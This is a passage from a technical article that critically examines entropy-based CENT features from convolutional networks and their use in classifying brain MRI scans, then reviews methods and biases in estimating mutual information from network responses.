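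H(Y|C′,F) < H(Y|C″,F)

The responses should then have low entropy for an image from C′ and high entropy for an image from C″, so the entropy indicates which group the image came from. Other filters divide the classes differently, and several entropies together can narrow the image down to one class. Chaddad and colleagues estimate that, if every filter split the classes cleanly, log₂ N filters could give each of N classes its own code, so ten filters would be enough for 1,000 classes.

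Nasiri connects low entropy with the theory of matched filters, which engineers use to detect a known signal in noise. If the noise adds to the signal and has a mean of zero, the best detector is a filter that resembles the signal, and its response peaks where the signal occurs. Nasiri illustrates this with a class of flower pictures. A filter resembling a pink flower gives a high peak and low entropy, while one resembling a black wheel gives a low peak and high entropy. On this view, entropy measures how well a filter matches the content of a class.

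For example, suppose a feature map has 16 positions. If the flower filter responds strongly at one position and gives 0 at the other 15, the entropy of the histogram is 0.34 bits. If the wheel filter responds weakly everywhere, with its responses spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 2 bits.

### Computing the features

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a network on labelled images, or take one that somebody has already trained.
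2. Pass one image through the network and sort the responses in each feature map into a histogram. Chaddad and colleagues used 256 bins for brain scans.
3. Calculate −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the fraction of the responses in each bin. This gives one number per filter. Putting all of a layer's responses into one histogram gives one number per layer instead.
4. Do the same for other images, and train a random forest to predict their classes from these numbers.

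The entropy calculation cannot use class labels, because the class of a new image is what the forest has to predict. Labels matter only for training the network and the forest, which serves here as a probe.

The theory and the procedure therefore use different entropies. The theory uses H(Y|C = c), the entropy of the responses to all images of a class taken together. A CENT feature is H(Y|X = x), the within-image entropy of one image x, which leaves out the variation between images of the class. Suppose a filter gives a nearly uniform map for every cat, but at a different level for each cat. Its CENT feature would then be close to zero for every cat, while the class entropy could be high.

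The description also depends on whether entropy is computed per filter or per layer. If a layer's maps are the same size and share the same bins, the entropy of their combined histogram is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual maps. The gap measures how much the filters' response distributions differ. For example, ten filters that each output a different constant have individual entropies of zero, but their combined histogram has an entropy of 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

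### Gaps in the derivation

Classification can be impossible even when the conditional entropy is zero, as with the filter in the last section that never fires. Lowering H(Y|C,F) helps only if H(Y|F), the overall uncertainty about the responses, does not fall by as much.

The inequality H(Y|C) ≥ H(Y|C,F) holds for any filters, even untrained ones. The random variable F identifies the filter that produced a response, so H(Y|C) is the entropy of all the filters' responses mixed together. Suppose one untrained filter outputs 0 for every image and another outputs 1. The mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the filter reduces it to zero, yet neither filter carries any information about the class.

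The argument depends on the claim that entropy is low for C′ and high for C″, which Chaddad and colleagues assume instead of deriving. They write that it holds "by definition", but C′ is defined as the group of classes for which the filters are informative, and that does not fix the entropy of the responses. In the flower example, the wheel filter could have the lower entropy. If its bias is sufficiently negative, all its weak responses fall below zero and rectification turns them into 0. Its entropy then drops from 2 bits to zero, below the flower filter's 0.34 bits. And the flower filter's entropy would rise if the picture showed a meadow, with flowers of many sizes at many positions.

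The division into two groups is especially hard to apply when there are only two classes, as in the brain studies. Evidence that a scan shows Alzheimer's disease is also evidence against a healthy brain. A filter that helps to recognise one class therefore helps to recognise the other, and it is unclear which class belongs in C″.

Good classification results do not confirm the assumption either. A random forest can use any difference in entropy between classes, so it would work just as well if a filter's responses had higher entropy for the classes it is tuned to.

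Luo and Wu interpret low entropy in the opposite way. Their method, which Nasiri reviews, shrinks a network by removing filters whose output has low entropy, because they treat such filters as less informative. Nasiri found that the average entropy for photographs of metronomes fell from one convolutional layer to the next, and attributed this to more informative features in the later layers. The smaller maps in later layers may explain part of the fall. The maps in the first layer have 54 × 54 = 2,916 positions, while those in the last three layers have 13 × 13 = 169, and a histogram of 169 responses cannot have an entropy above 7.4 bits (log₂ 169), however many bins it has.

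Chaddad and colleagues also use the data processing inequality to explain why features from all layers should do better than the network's final output. As the first section noted, they state the inequality backwards for the chain they name. Nasiri states the principle correctly in words, that the two ends of a chain share less information than the input shares with an intermediate stage, but reverses it in the formula. For a chain that runs from class to image to successive layers, the correct inequality allows early layers to hold class information that the output has lost. CENT features may still not recover this information, because each entropy summarizes a layer and can hold no more class information than that layer does.

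### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

CENT features could be useful even though the derivation fails. The main test uses OASIS (the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies), a public collection of MRI scans from 416 people aged 18 to 96. Chaddad and colleagues selected scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 98 healthy people, all aged 60 or over. The two groups had similar demographics. The network has the two convolutional layers of ten filters described in the first section, then a fully connected layer of 128 units and a two-class softmax output.

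The network was trained on 50 scans from each group and tested on the other 98. The random forest was evaluated by five-fold cross-validation, in which the scans are split into five parts and the forest is trained on four and tested on the fifth, until each part has served as the test set. The result is the average AUC over the five rounds.

Three features, one for each layer before the output, gave an AUC of 93.6%, about 12 points higher than that of the network's softmax output. Using 21 features, one for each of the 20 convolutional filters and one for the fully connected layer, gave 93.94%. Individually, features from the second convolutional layer generally did better than those from the first, and the fully connected layer's feature came in between.

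Chaddad and colleagues report the three-feature result as 94.6% in their abstract but as 93.6% in their results and discussion. The difference matters little, because an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 2.6 points with 98 test scans. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show that 21 features are better than three, or that 93.6% is a real improvement on 93.4%, the best earlier OASIS result they cite. The 12-point gap between the CENT features and the softmax output is much harder to attribute to chance.

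However, the CENT features had the benefit of more labelled scans than the softmax output, which relied only on the 100 that had trained the network. In each round, the forest also learned from about 78 of the 98 scans that the network had not seen. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from entropy.

This assumes that the forest used only scans that the network had not trained on. That is not certain, because Chaddad and colleagues call the scans they divided into five parts "training images". If these included the network's own training scans, the filters would already have adapted to the labels of some test scans, and the AUC could be too high. But Chaddad and colleagues also say that they tested on the remaining subjects. In a later paper, *Deep radiomic features from MRI scans predict survival outcome of recurrent glioblastoma*, Chaddad, Zhang and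 colleagues (2019) say that training the network and the classifier on separate sets makes this kind of method less prone to overfitting (fitting peculiarities of the training data that do not recur in new data).

A better comparison would train the same forest on the 128 outputs of the fully connected layer, or train the whole network on all 178 scans. Giving the forest the softmax output would not make the comparison much fairer, because with two classes that output amounts to a single number, and the forest could do little to improve the ranking it already gives.

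Nasiri ran a more even comparison on 200 two-dimensional slices of MRI scans, half of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. The network was VGG-F, which has five convolutional layers and which other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One forest of 800 trees learned from 1,088 CENT features, one per convolutional filter, and another learned from the network's 1,000 softmax probabilities. Both forests had the same labels, and their AUCs were about equal. The CENT features thus lost the advantage they had in the three-dimensional study, but the network and images also differed, so this result cannot show how much the extra labels contributed there.

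The softmax output of the three-dimensional network was also a weak baseline. The network's convolutional layers have fewer than 1,000 weights, excluding biases, but its fully connected layer connects 40,960 responses to 128 units and so has about 5.2 million. Fitting that many weights to 100 scans makes overfitting likely. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* reviews earlier work and reports that neural networks typically separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with about 90% accuracy, though this varies with the diagnostic criteria, data type and processing. One study it lists, by Suk and colleagues, combined MRI with PET, another type of brain scan, and reached an AUC of 98.8%. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, and the data differ, but the softmax output's AUC of about 82% is low for this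 task.

As a control, Chaddad and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly shuffled class labels and, as they expected, the classification was uninformative. This makes it less likely that an error in the evaluation produced the high AUC. But if they shuffled the labels for the forest as well as for the network, as their description suggests, no feature of the scans could have predicted them, so the control does not test whether the filters need to be tuned to the classes. Testing that would require training the network on shuffled labels and the forest on the true ones.

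### Age and sex

The method can also classify scans by age group. Chaddad and colleagues took 329 scans of healthy people from OASIS and split them into young and old at the median age. They trained the network on 100 scans from each group and tested on the remaining 129, again with cross-validation for the forest. The three layer-wise features gave an AUC of 93.34%, almost 14 points higher than the softmax output.

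They report that the fully connected layer gave the best single feature for age. Nasiri describes an experiment with the same numbers of scans and the same AUC, but names the second convolutional layer as the most informative. This discrepancy makes it hard to tell where in the network the information about age is located.

*Deep Radiomic Analysis Based on Modeling Information Flow in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chaddad, Toews and colleagues, 2019), a journal version, adds a third task, telling male from female brains. The table compares the two publications' results.

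| Task | Publication | AUC with CENT features (%) | AUC with the network's softmax output (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 2017, three features | 93.6 | about 82 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 2017, 21 features | 93.9 | about 82 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 2019 | 93.9 | 81.6 |
| Young or old | 2017, three features | 93.3 | about 79 |
| Young or old | 2019 | 96.7 | 79.4 |
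| Male or female | 2019 | 71.9 | 63.1 |

For age, the AUC with CENT features is more than three points higher in 2019, while the softmax result is about the same. The CENT features outperformed the softmax output in all three tasks. Their advantage was smallest for sex, at about nine points, and an AUC of 71.9% is far from reliable classification.

### Noisy photographs

Nasiri's experiments give mixed support for the claim in the thesis abstract that CENT features are resistant to noise. Nasiri took 1,100 photographs of bell peppers that VGG-F had classified correctly and turned about 14% of the pixels black or white at random. The network then classified 420 of the noisy photographs as strawberries. Nasiri trained random forests to separate these noisy peppers from photographs of strawberries, using either CENT features or softmax probabilities, under three conditions.

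In the first condition, the forests were trained on clean photographs of both classes and tested on noisy ones. Nasiri concludes that the noise affected the CENT features too and led to misclassification. This condition tests noise resistance most directly, because the classifier sees no noise during training.

In the second, both the training and the test photographs were noisy. The softmax probabilities then gave very high accuracy, slightly better than the CENT features. So the softmax output still contained enough information to tell the two classes apart, even though the network's top prediction was strawberry for every pepper.

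In the third case, the peppers were noisy and the strawberries were clean. CENT features gave perfect classification, about 1% better than the softmax probabilities. Nasiri acknowledges that the score was perfect because only one class had noise. The forest could succeed by detecting noise, without distinguishing peppers from strawberries. When Nasiri trained a forest to separate noisy peppers from clean ones, it relied mostly on filters in the early layers. This makes sense because those filters respond to fine detail, and black and white specks change their responses across the whole map.

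Nasiri also repeated the tests with heavier noise, which made the network mistake some peppers for cucumbers. With clean training photographs and noisy test photographs, the CENT features did better than the softmax probabilities. They may therefore tolerate some kinds of noise better, but the strawberry results show that this does not hold in general.

### What the entropy of a map can capture

CENT features may work for a simpler reason than the one Chaddad and colleagues give. The entropy of a map summarises how much of the map is active and how varied the active responses are. Let q be the fraction of positions where a rectified filter gives a positive response, and let H₊ be the entropy of those positive responses alone. If zero has a bin to itself, the entropy of the map is

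H = h(q) + q H₊

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of whether a position is active.

For example, suppose the positive responses are spread evenly over 16 bins, so H₊ is 4 bits. A filter that is active at 10% of positions gives an entropy of 0.87 bits, and one that is active at 20% gives 1.52 bits. The entropy keeps rising until about 94% of the map is active. If a filter detects a structure, images with more of that structure will therefore usually have higher entropy, whereas under the original argument, classes that suit the filter should have low entropy.

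The effect of rectification fits this explanation. Chaddad and colleagues found that CENT features worked significantly better when computed after rectification. They suggest that, without it, a filter could respond strongly positively to one group of classes and strongly negatively to another. Entropy cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on how often each value occurs, not on the values themselves. Suppose that a filter's responses are spread evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4 for cats and over −1, −2, −3 and −4 for dogs. Before rectification, the entropy is 2 bits for both. Rectification leaves the responses to cats unchanged, so their entropy is still 2 bits, but it sets every response to dogs to 0, so their entropy falls to zero and the two classes are perfectly separated.

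If the responses cluster around zero without rectification, entropy mainly measures how widely they spread. Chaddad and colleagues suggest approximating them with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. With a scale b and narrow bins of width w, its entropy is approximately

H ≈ log₂(2eb/w)

where e is about 2.718. Doubling the typical size of the responses therefore adds one bit.

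Differences of this kind are plausible in brain scans. Both Alzheimer's disease and normal ageing shrink the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and enlarge the fluid-filled spaces, which changes how much boundary between tissue and fluid a scan contains. A filter only two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide can respond to such boundaries, so the entropy of its map could differ between the groups even without training on the disease. Chaddad and colleagues cite their earlier work, which used the entropy of derivative filters, designed by hand to respond to changes in brightness, to characterise Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. Training the same forest on entropies from a network with random weights would show how much the trained filters add.

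Entropy is a limited description of a map because it ignores position. A change near the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory that Alzheimer's disease damages, counts the same as a similar change anywhere else. Chaddad and colleagues suggest calculating entropy for separate regions in future work. Maps with very different contents can also have the same entropy, as the last section showed.

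Another argument for CENT is that it uses all the layers. The network's output depends only on what reaches the last layer, and a layer fitted to too few scans may discard useful information or combine it badly. CENT features from earlier layers don't pass through the later ones. They also reduce hundreds of thousands of responses to a few numbers, so a forest trained on 78 scans is less likely to overfit.

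A network could in principle learn to calculate such summaries itself. In *Testing the Ability of Convolutional Neural Networks to Learn Radiomic Features*, Klyuzhin, Lavista Ferres and colleagues consider radiomic features, which are numerical descriptions of medical images. They note that a network can in theory approximate hand-designed features as well as others, but that learning them may take a prohibitively large number of training samples. Calculating entropy directly avoids this problem, which may be why it helped so much with only 100 training scans.

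### Later uses

In later work, the group treats entropy as one of many texture measures. In their study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, Chaddad, Zhang and colleagues describe their earlier CENT features as "texture descriptors" and replace them with 41 measures. Six describe the histogram of a feature map, including its mean, variance and entropy. The others describe spatial patterns, such as how often certain values occur next to each other and how large the patches of similar values are.

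They calculated these measures from the 20 feature maps of a network trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease, and averaged each measure over the maps. They then used a random forest to predict which of 100 patients with recurrent glioblastoma would survive longer than the median of 14.88 months. The AUC was 89.15%, compared with 78.07% when they calculated the same 41 measures directly from the tumour images. This comparison isolates the network's contribution better than the comparison with the softmax output, because both results use the same measures and type of classifier.

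The result supports summarising feature maps by their texture, but it is weak evidence for entropy in particular. After correction for the number of tests, only high grey-level zone emphasis, which gives more weight to patches with high values, was significantly linked to survival on its own. The filters had learned to recognise a different disease, so they were useful without any tuning to the two survival groups.

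*Deep radiomic analysis for predicting coronavirus disease 2019 in computerized tomography* (Chaddad, Hassan and Desrosiers, 2022) applied deep radiomic analysis to COVID-19. The university's repository lists 28 citations of the 2019 article by Chaddad and colleagues, but a citation count doesn't show whether anyone has replicated the results. The results for CENT features described here all come from one group of collaborators, and all the three-dimensional tests use the same small network design on scans from a single collection. Tests by other researchers, with larger networks and scans from several hospitals, would show whether the features' advantage over a network's own output holds against a stronger baseline.

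## Estimating the measures from real responses

Most of the examples so far assumed that we know how likely each response is. In practice, a researcher has a trained network, a few hundred or thousand labelled images and a list of responses for each filter, and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, substitutes the observed frequencies for the true probabilities. It can give a value of several bits for a filter that carries no information about class.

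Much of what we know about such errors comes from neuroscience, where researchers study how much they can learn from a nerve cell's firing about what an animal has just seen. The stimulus corresponds to the class, and each presentation of it to an image.

### Sorting responses into bins

Two images rarely give exactly the same positive response, so counting responses requires grouping them into bins. Equal-width bins divide the range from the lowest to the highest response into equal intervals. They work badly when a few responses are very large. If a filter's responses run from 0 to 10 but 99% of them are below 1, the first of ten bins holds nearly all the responses. The binned response then has an entropy of at most about 0.11 bits, and it can't carry more class information than that, however well the exact responses separate the classes.

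Equal-count bins have boundaries chosen so that every bin holds the same number of responses. The entropy of the binned response is then at its maximum, log₂ K for K bins, and the result stays the same if we replace every response by, say, its square root. Panzeri and Treves (1996) used equal-count bins for simulated nerve cells in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*.

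Equal-count bins work poorly on rectified responses, because many of these are exactly zero and no boundary can separate equal values. In the network that Agrawal and colleagues studied, about 72% of the responses in the fifth convolutional layer were zero, so four "equal-count" bins end up holding 72%, 0%, 3% and 25% of the responses. Some software avoids this by ranking the responses and cutting the ranking into four equal parts, which requires breaking ties. If it breaks them by position in the file, and the file lists the images class by class, then zeros from the first classes go into the first bin and zeros from later classes go into the next. The estimate then includes class information that the responses don't contain. It is safer to give zero its own bin and divide only the positive responses into equal-count bins.

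The entropy of a continuous response depends on the bin width w. If f is the probability density of the response, a narrow bin at y has a probability of about f(y)w, so

H(Y) ≈ −Σ f(y)w log₂[f(y)w] ≈ −∫ f(y) log₂ f(y) dy − log₂ w

The integral doesn't depend on the bin width w, but −log₂ w grows without limit as w shrinks. The entropy of a rectified filter's binned responses grows more slowly, because all the zeros stay in one bin. If 28% of the responses are positive, halving w adds 0.28 bits instead of one.

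The width terms cancel in mutual information only while each bin holds many images from each class. Once the bins are so narrow that every image has its own, the estimate for a single filter has the same problem that Geiger described for whole layers. With ten equally common classes, even random responses give the maximum of 3.32 bits.

### Why small samples inflate the estimate

The error begins well before every image has its own bin. Suppose a bin has true probability p and we observe it with frequency p̂ in N independent samples. The frequency is correct on average and has variance p(1 − p)/N. But the curve −p ln p bends downwards, so random errors in p̂ lower its average value. The curve's second derivative is −1/p, and half of that times the variance gives an average error of about −(1 − p)/(2N). Over K bins, these errors add up to −(K − 1)/(2N). Dividing by ln 2 converts natural-logarithm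 units (nats) to bits, so the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

Mutual information equals H(Y) + H(C) − H(Y,C), where the joint entropy H(Y,C) treats each combination of bin and class as a separate outcome. With M classes there are KM combinations, so the joint entropy is much further below its true value than the other two. Because we subtract it, the mutual information comes out too high:

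bias ≈ [(KM − 1) − (K − 1) − (M − 1)] / (2N ln 2) = (K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Panzeri and Treves give the same expression for the case where every class can produce a response in every bin, and trace it to work by Miller in 1955.

The table applies the formula to 300 images, 30 from each of ten classes. The last column gives the average plug-in estimate, calculated directly for equal-count bins, for a filter whose responses are independent of the class. The true value is zero in every row.

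| Number of bins | Bias according to the formula (bits) | Average estimate for an uninformative filter (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 5.5 | 3.06 |

With 4 bins the formula is accurate and the error is small. With 30 bins, the useless filter scores higher than filter B in the earlier example, which carries 0.531 bits. With 256 bins, the formula predicts a bias above 3.32 bits, which is impossible for ten classes. It assumes that every combination of bin and class contains many images, but here 300 images share 2,560 combinations. The estimate has failed as well, since it gives a useless filter 92% of the maximum. (The 256-bin histograms behind CENT features are less exposed to this problem, because each describes the many responses in one map and involves no class labels.)

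Repeating the calculation on other random samples would not expose the error. An uninformative filter would score close to 3.06 bits nearly every time, so the error bars would be narrow but centered on the wrong value. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error of the common estimators, and that estimates can remain biased even after a "bias correction". More data reduce the bias in the formula only if the number of bins, K, grows more slowly than the number of images, N.

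### Neighbouring positions are not independent samples

The N in the formula is the number of independent samples. When Y is the response at a random position, N should not include every position, because responses from the same image are not independent. With maps of 13 × 13 positions, 300 images supply 50,700 responses, and using that number as N would underestimate the bias at 0.03 bits for 256 bins.

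That figure is far too optimistic. Two adjacent placements of a 3×3 filter, one pixel apart, share six of their nine pixels. The overlap is larger in deeper layers, where each response depends on a wider patch of the image. Even distant positions share the photograph's lighting and background. In the extreme case, the brightness filter described earlier gives the same response everywhere in an image. Its 169 responses per image provide no more evidence about the class than one does, so N is 300 and the estimate for an uninformative filter is about 3 bits, not 0.03. Most filters fall between this case and full independence.

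The same problem affects any procedure that assigns an image's label to each position in its map, as the label-entropy procedure of Agrawal and colleagues does. Any check should therefore resample or shuffle whole images, not single positions, and keep crops of the same photograph together.

### Ways to reduce the error

The easiest remedy is to use fewer bins. A neuroscience study, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, used three bins for its main analyses, then checked that the patterns were stable with five, seven and nine. But using too few bins loses real information. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many bins as there are trials per stimulus, which would be 30 in our example, if one also corrects for the bias. They also ask for at least as many trials per stimulus as there are stimuli, which means at least a million images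 for 1,000 image classes.

Subtracting (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2N ln 2) is the simplest correction, but it can remove too much. Suppose that each of the ten classes can produce responses in only three of the 30 bins, and no two classes share a bin. The response then identifies the class perfectly, and only 30 of the 300 combinations of bin and class can occur. The more general formula of Panzeri and Treves counts only these possible combinations and gives a bias of −0.02 bits. The simple formula would subtract 0.63 bits from an estimate that was nearly right.

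Counting only the combinations that occur in the data also fails, because the count is too low: more images would have filled more of them. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate the number of possible combinations with a Bayesian method. In their simulation with 16 stimuli and 16 bins, the uncorrected estimate needed 256 trials per stimulus to bring its bias down to the few per cent of information lost by binning. The corrected estimate reached similar precision with 16 trials per stimulus.

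Shuffling the labels gives an estimate of the limited-sample bias without a formula. We randomly reassign the class labels among the images, recalculate the mutual information, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Shuffling breaks any link between response and class, so whatever information remains comes from the limited sample. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* notes that this remainder is not zero, and subtracts the average of 100 shuffled values from the original estimate. The study also counts a cell as informative only if its original value exceeds all 100 shuffled values. A filter that carries no information about class passes this test about once in 101 times, so a layer of 512 such filters would yield about five false positives.

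Subtracting the value obtained with shuffled labels overcorrects for the same reason as the simple formula. Shuffling spreads every class over all the bins, including those its real responses could never fall in. In the example with three bins per class, the shuffled value averages 0.75 bits, and subtracting it reduces a perfect 3.32 bits to about 2.6. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports a milder effect, a slight underestimate when the true information is high. Shuffling is therefore better for deciding whether a filter carries any class information than for measuring how much a highly informative filter carries.

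A correction does not always make it safe to keep adding bins. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* describes estimates that kept rising with the number of bins, even though the study used an entropy estimator designed for small samples. The study therefore added a shuffling correction.

Held-out data give an estimate that errs on the low side. We use one part of the images to estimate q(c|y), the probability of each class given the bin, and score the other part with

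H(C) + average of log₂ q(c|y)

where c is each held-out image's true class and y its bin. On average this can't exceed I(Y;C), because wrong probabilities only lower the score. For a useless filter it tends to be slightly negative. The probabilities must never be zero, which one can ensure by adding 1 to every count. Probes use the same principle with a more flexible classifier. The network itself shouldn't have trained on any of these images, since its filters may separate familiar images better than new ones.

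We can also look at how the estimate changes with sample size. If the bias is proportional to 1/N, halving the number of images doubles it. In the four-bin example, estimates for a useless filter from all 300 images, from halves and from thirds would average about 0.07, 0.13 and 0.20 bits. Plotted against 1/N, these lie on a straight line that reaches roughly zero at 1/N = 0, the value for an unlimited sample. With 256 bins, the estimates would be 3.06 bits from all the images and about 3.3 bits from both halves and thirds, which don't lie on a straight line, so extrapolation won't work.

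### Infinite information about the image

Some researchers also measure I(X;Y), the information that a response carries about the image X itself. In a network without added noise, the image determines the pooled response or the whole map exactly, so I(X;Y) equals H(Y). If the response is continuous, the binned estimate of I(X;Y) grows without limit as the bins get narrower. Achille and colleagues therefore call the information between such a network's input and output degenerate, or infinite.

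*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Let X be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let Y be the same number sorted into n equal bins. Then I(X;Y) = log₂ n, so recording Y more precisely, with 256 bins instead of 4, is enough to raise the mutual information from 2 bits to 8.

Digital images and computer numbers are discrete, so the exact value is finite in practice, but it is still very large and we can't measure it from a finite sample. If N images all give different responses, the plug-in estimate with fine bins is log₂ N.

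Information about the class does not have this problem, because it cannot exceed H(C), whether or not Y is continuous. With unlimited data, the estimate would converge to the true value as the bins became finer.

This difference matters in the dispute over compression during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that a network first learns to fit the labels and then compresses, losing information about the input. Armano summarises the objections. Saxe and colleagues (2018) observed that compression depends on the activation function and may not appear in networks with rectification. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) found that it doesn't appear consistently and may result from the random search in training. Amjad and Geiger suggested that it may be an artefact of the way mutual information is estimated.

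Even a single unit can appear to compress its input. Suppose a unit multiplies an input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, by a weight and then applies the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With 20 equal bins from −1 to 1 and a weight of 1, the binned response has an entropy of 4.0 bits. If training raises the weight to 100, nearly all responses fall into the two end bins and the entropy drops to 1.2 bits. Yet each input still produces a different response, so in exact arithmetic no information has been lost. If we replace tanh with rectification and keep bins of the same width, with a separate bin for zero, the same change in weight raises the entropy from 2.7 to 6.0 bits. The measured compression or expansion describes how the responses are spread over the bins.

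### Matrix-based entropy

Binning is infeasible for whole feature maps, because even two bins for each of 169 positions would give 2¹⁶⁹ combinations. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018) replace bins with similarities between images. Their estimator uses Rényi entropies, a family with a parameter α that approaches Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1. They set α to 1.01. The calculation has five steps.

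1. Take a batch of n images, 128 in their experiments, and record a filter's map for each.
2. For every pair of maps, convert the distance d between them into a similarity exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Identical maps have a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0.
3. Put the similarities in an n × n matrix and divide by n. The matrix's eigenvalues λ are then non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities.
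4. Calculate the entropy, S = log₂(Σ λ^α) / (1 − α).
5. For the joint entropy of two variables, multiply their matrices entry by entry, rescale so that the diagonal adds up to 1, and repeat step 4. The mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy.

If all the maps are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is zero. If the maps form two equal groups, identical within each group and very different between groups, two eigenvalues are 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit. If all 128 maps are very different from one another, every eigenvalue is 1/128 and the entropy is 7 bits, the maximum for a batch of this size.

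The kernel width σ affects the estimate much as the bin width does. Yu and colleagues measured information about the input, but we could measure class information by setting the second matrix's entries to 1 for pairs of images from the same class and 0 otherwise. With ten equally common classes, a very small σ makes all distinct maps look unrelated, and the estimate is 3.32 bits for any filter. A very large σ makes them all look alike and the estimate is zero, so the choice of σ alone can move the estimate across its entire possible range.

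Yu and colleagues set σ with Silverman's rule of thumb, σ = h × n^(−1/(4+d)), where d here is the number of dimensions. With a batch of 128, the second factor is 0.38 for single numbers and 0.99 for images of 28 × 28 pixels, so for these images σ is practically equal to h. They chose h by experiment, using 5 for the layers' responses and 0.1 for the error signals that training sends backwards. The choice matters a great deal, because halving σ from 5 to 2.5 lowers the similarity of two images at a distance of 10 from 0.14 to 0.0003.

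In tests on four image collections, the estimated information about the input mostly fell from layer to layer, as the data processing inequality requires. The estimates for the error signals broke the expected order in a few places. Yu and colleagues suggest that the errors become so small late in training that Silverman's rule no longer gives a suitable kernel width. Agreement with the inequality doesn't establish that the estimated values in bits are accurate.

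Multiplying matrices can also combine all the filters in a layer, but this can push the joint entropy towards its maximum. If two images have a similarity of 0.8 under each of 30 filters, their combined similarity is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001. With enough filters and a fixed width, all images look unrelated and the joint entropy approaches 7 bits regardless of what the filters detect.

### Neural estimators

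Another approach trains a second network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A real pair might be a feature map and the class of the same image, and a mismatched pair would combine the map with the class of another image. The better the critic can do, the more information the two variables must share. The MINE estimator, for example, adjusts a critic T to maximise

E_real[T] − ln E_mismatched[e^T]

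where E denotes an average. For the best possible critic and unlimited data this equals the mutual information in nats. InfoNCE, a related method, asks the critic to find each item's true partner among all those in the batch. Its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. That is ample for ten classes but not for 1,000.

Foresti and colleagues cite a more general limit from McAllester and Stratos. Without assumptions about the data, no method can use N samples to guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information much larger than log N. The example of the number sorted into n bins illustrates why, since N samples can show at most N different values. The limit is severe for information about the image, which may be infinite, but it is rarely a problem for class information, because with 300 samples log₂ N is 8.2 bits and ten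 classes need only 3.32.

A critic can also memorise its training pairs. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that the estimate on the critic's training data kept rising past the true value without any visible warning, while the estimate on held-out data rose and then collapsed. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks and report the training-data estimate at that point. They then extrapolate from subsets of the data, as described above, and report failure if the points don't lie on a line.

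They tested this on pairs of distorted handwritten digits. The two images in a pair showed the same digit but had nothing else in common, so the true information was log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. With 16,384 pairs they estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, although the method gave underestimates with fewer than about 4,000 pairs. In simulations with 500-dimensional data and 4 bits of true information, 256 samples were enough when the dependence ran through only ten hidden variables, but even about 100,000 were too few when it ran through 500. The method therefore depends on the data having a simple underlying structure, which a researcher usually can't verify in advance.

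Recent comparisons disagree about which estimator is best. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested several estimators on simulated data, digits and text, where the true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits. InfoNCE-anchor, the paper's proposed variant, came closest to the true values overall. Foresti and colleagues did not include that variant in their larger comparison, and concluded that there is "no universal winner".

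Their image tests also used pairs from the same class. The table gives the errors when the true value was 3.3 bits, converted from nats. The digits were raw images of 784 pixels. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, and a trained network had reduced each one to 16 numbers.

| Estimator | Error for raw digits (bits) | Error for compressed photographs (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KSG (distances to nearest neighbours) | too slow to finish | 0.00 |
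| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| NWJ (a critic with a different objective) | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow to finish | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion models) | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| MINDE-J (diffusion models) | numerically unstable | 9.38 |

An error of 9.38 bits is almost three times the quantity being measured. KSG, the simplest method in the table, was the most accurate on the compressed photographs, and Foresti and colleagues found that methods of this kind also did best on low-dimensional data in general. KSG did worse when one variable was continuous and the other discrete, as with a filter's response and a class label. For a single pooled response, a histogram with a few bins and a shuffled-label check is therefore a reasonable choice, and a critic offers little advantage.

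For whole maps or layers, Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. The estimate then describes the compressed data, which may hold much less class information than the original. If the compressing network learned from the labels of the same images, it may have memorised some of those labels, and the estimate could again be too high. The images used for the estimate should therefore be new to the compressing network as well.

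## Class information spread across several filters

A histogram can measure the class information of a single filter, but a network's final layer combines the responses of many filters. The sum of the single-filter scores can be higher or lower than the class information the filters carry together.

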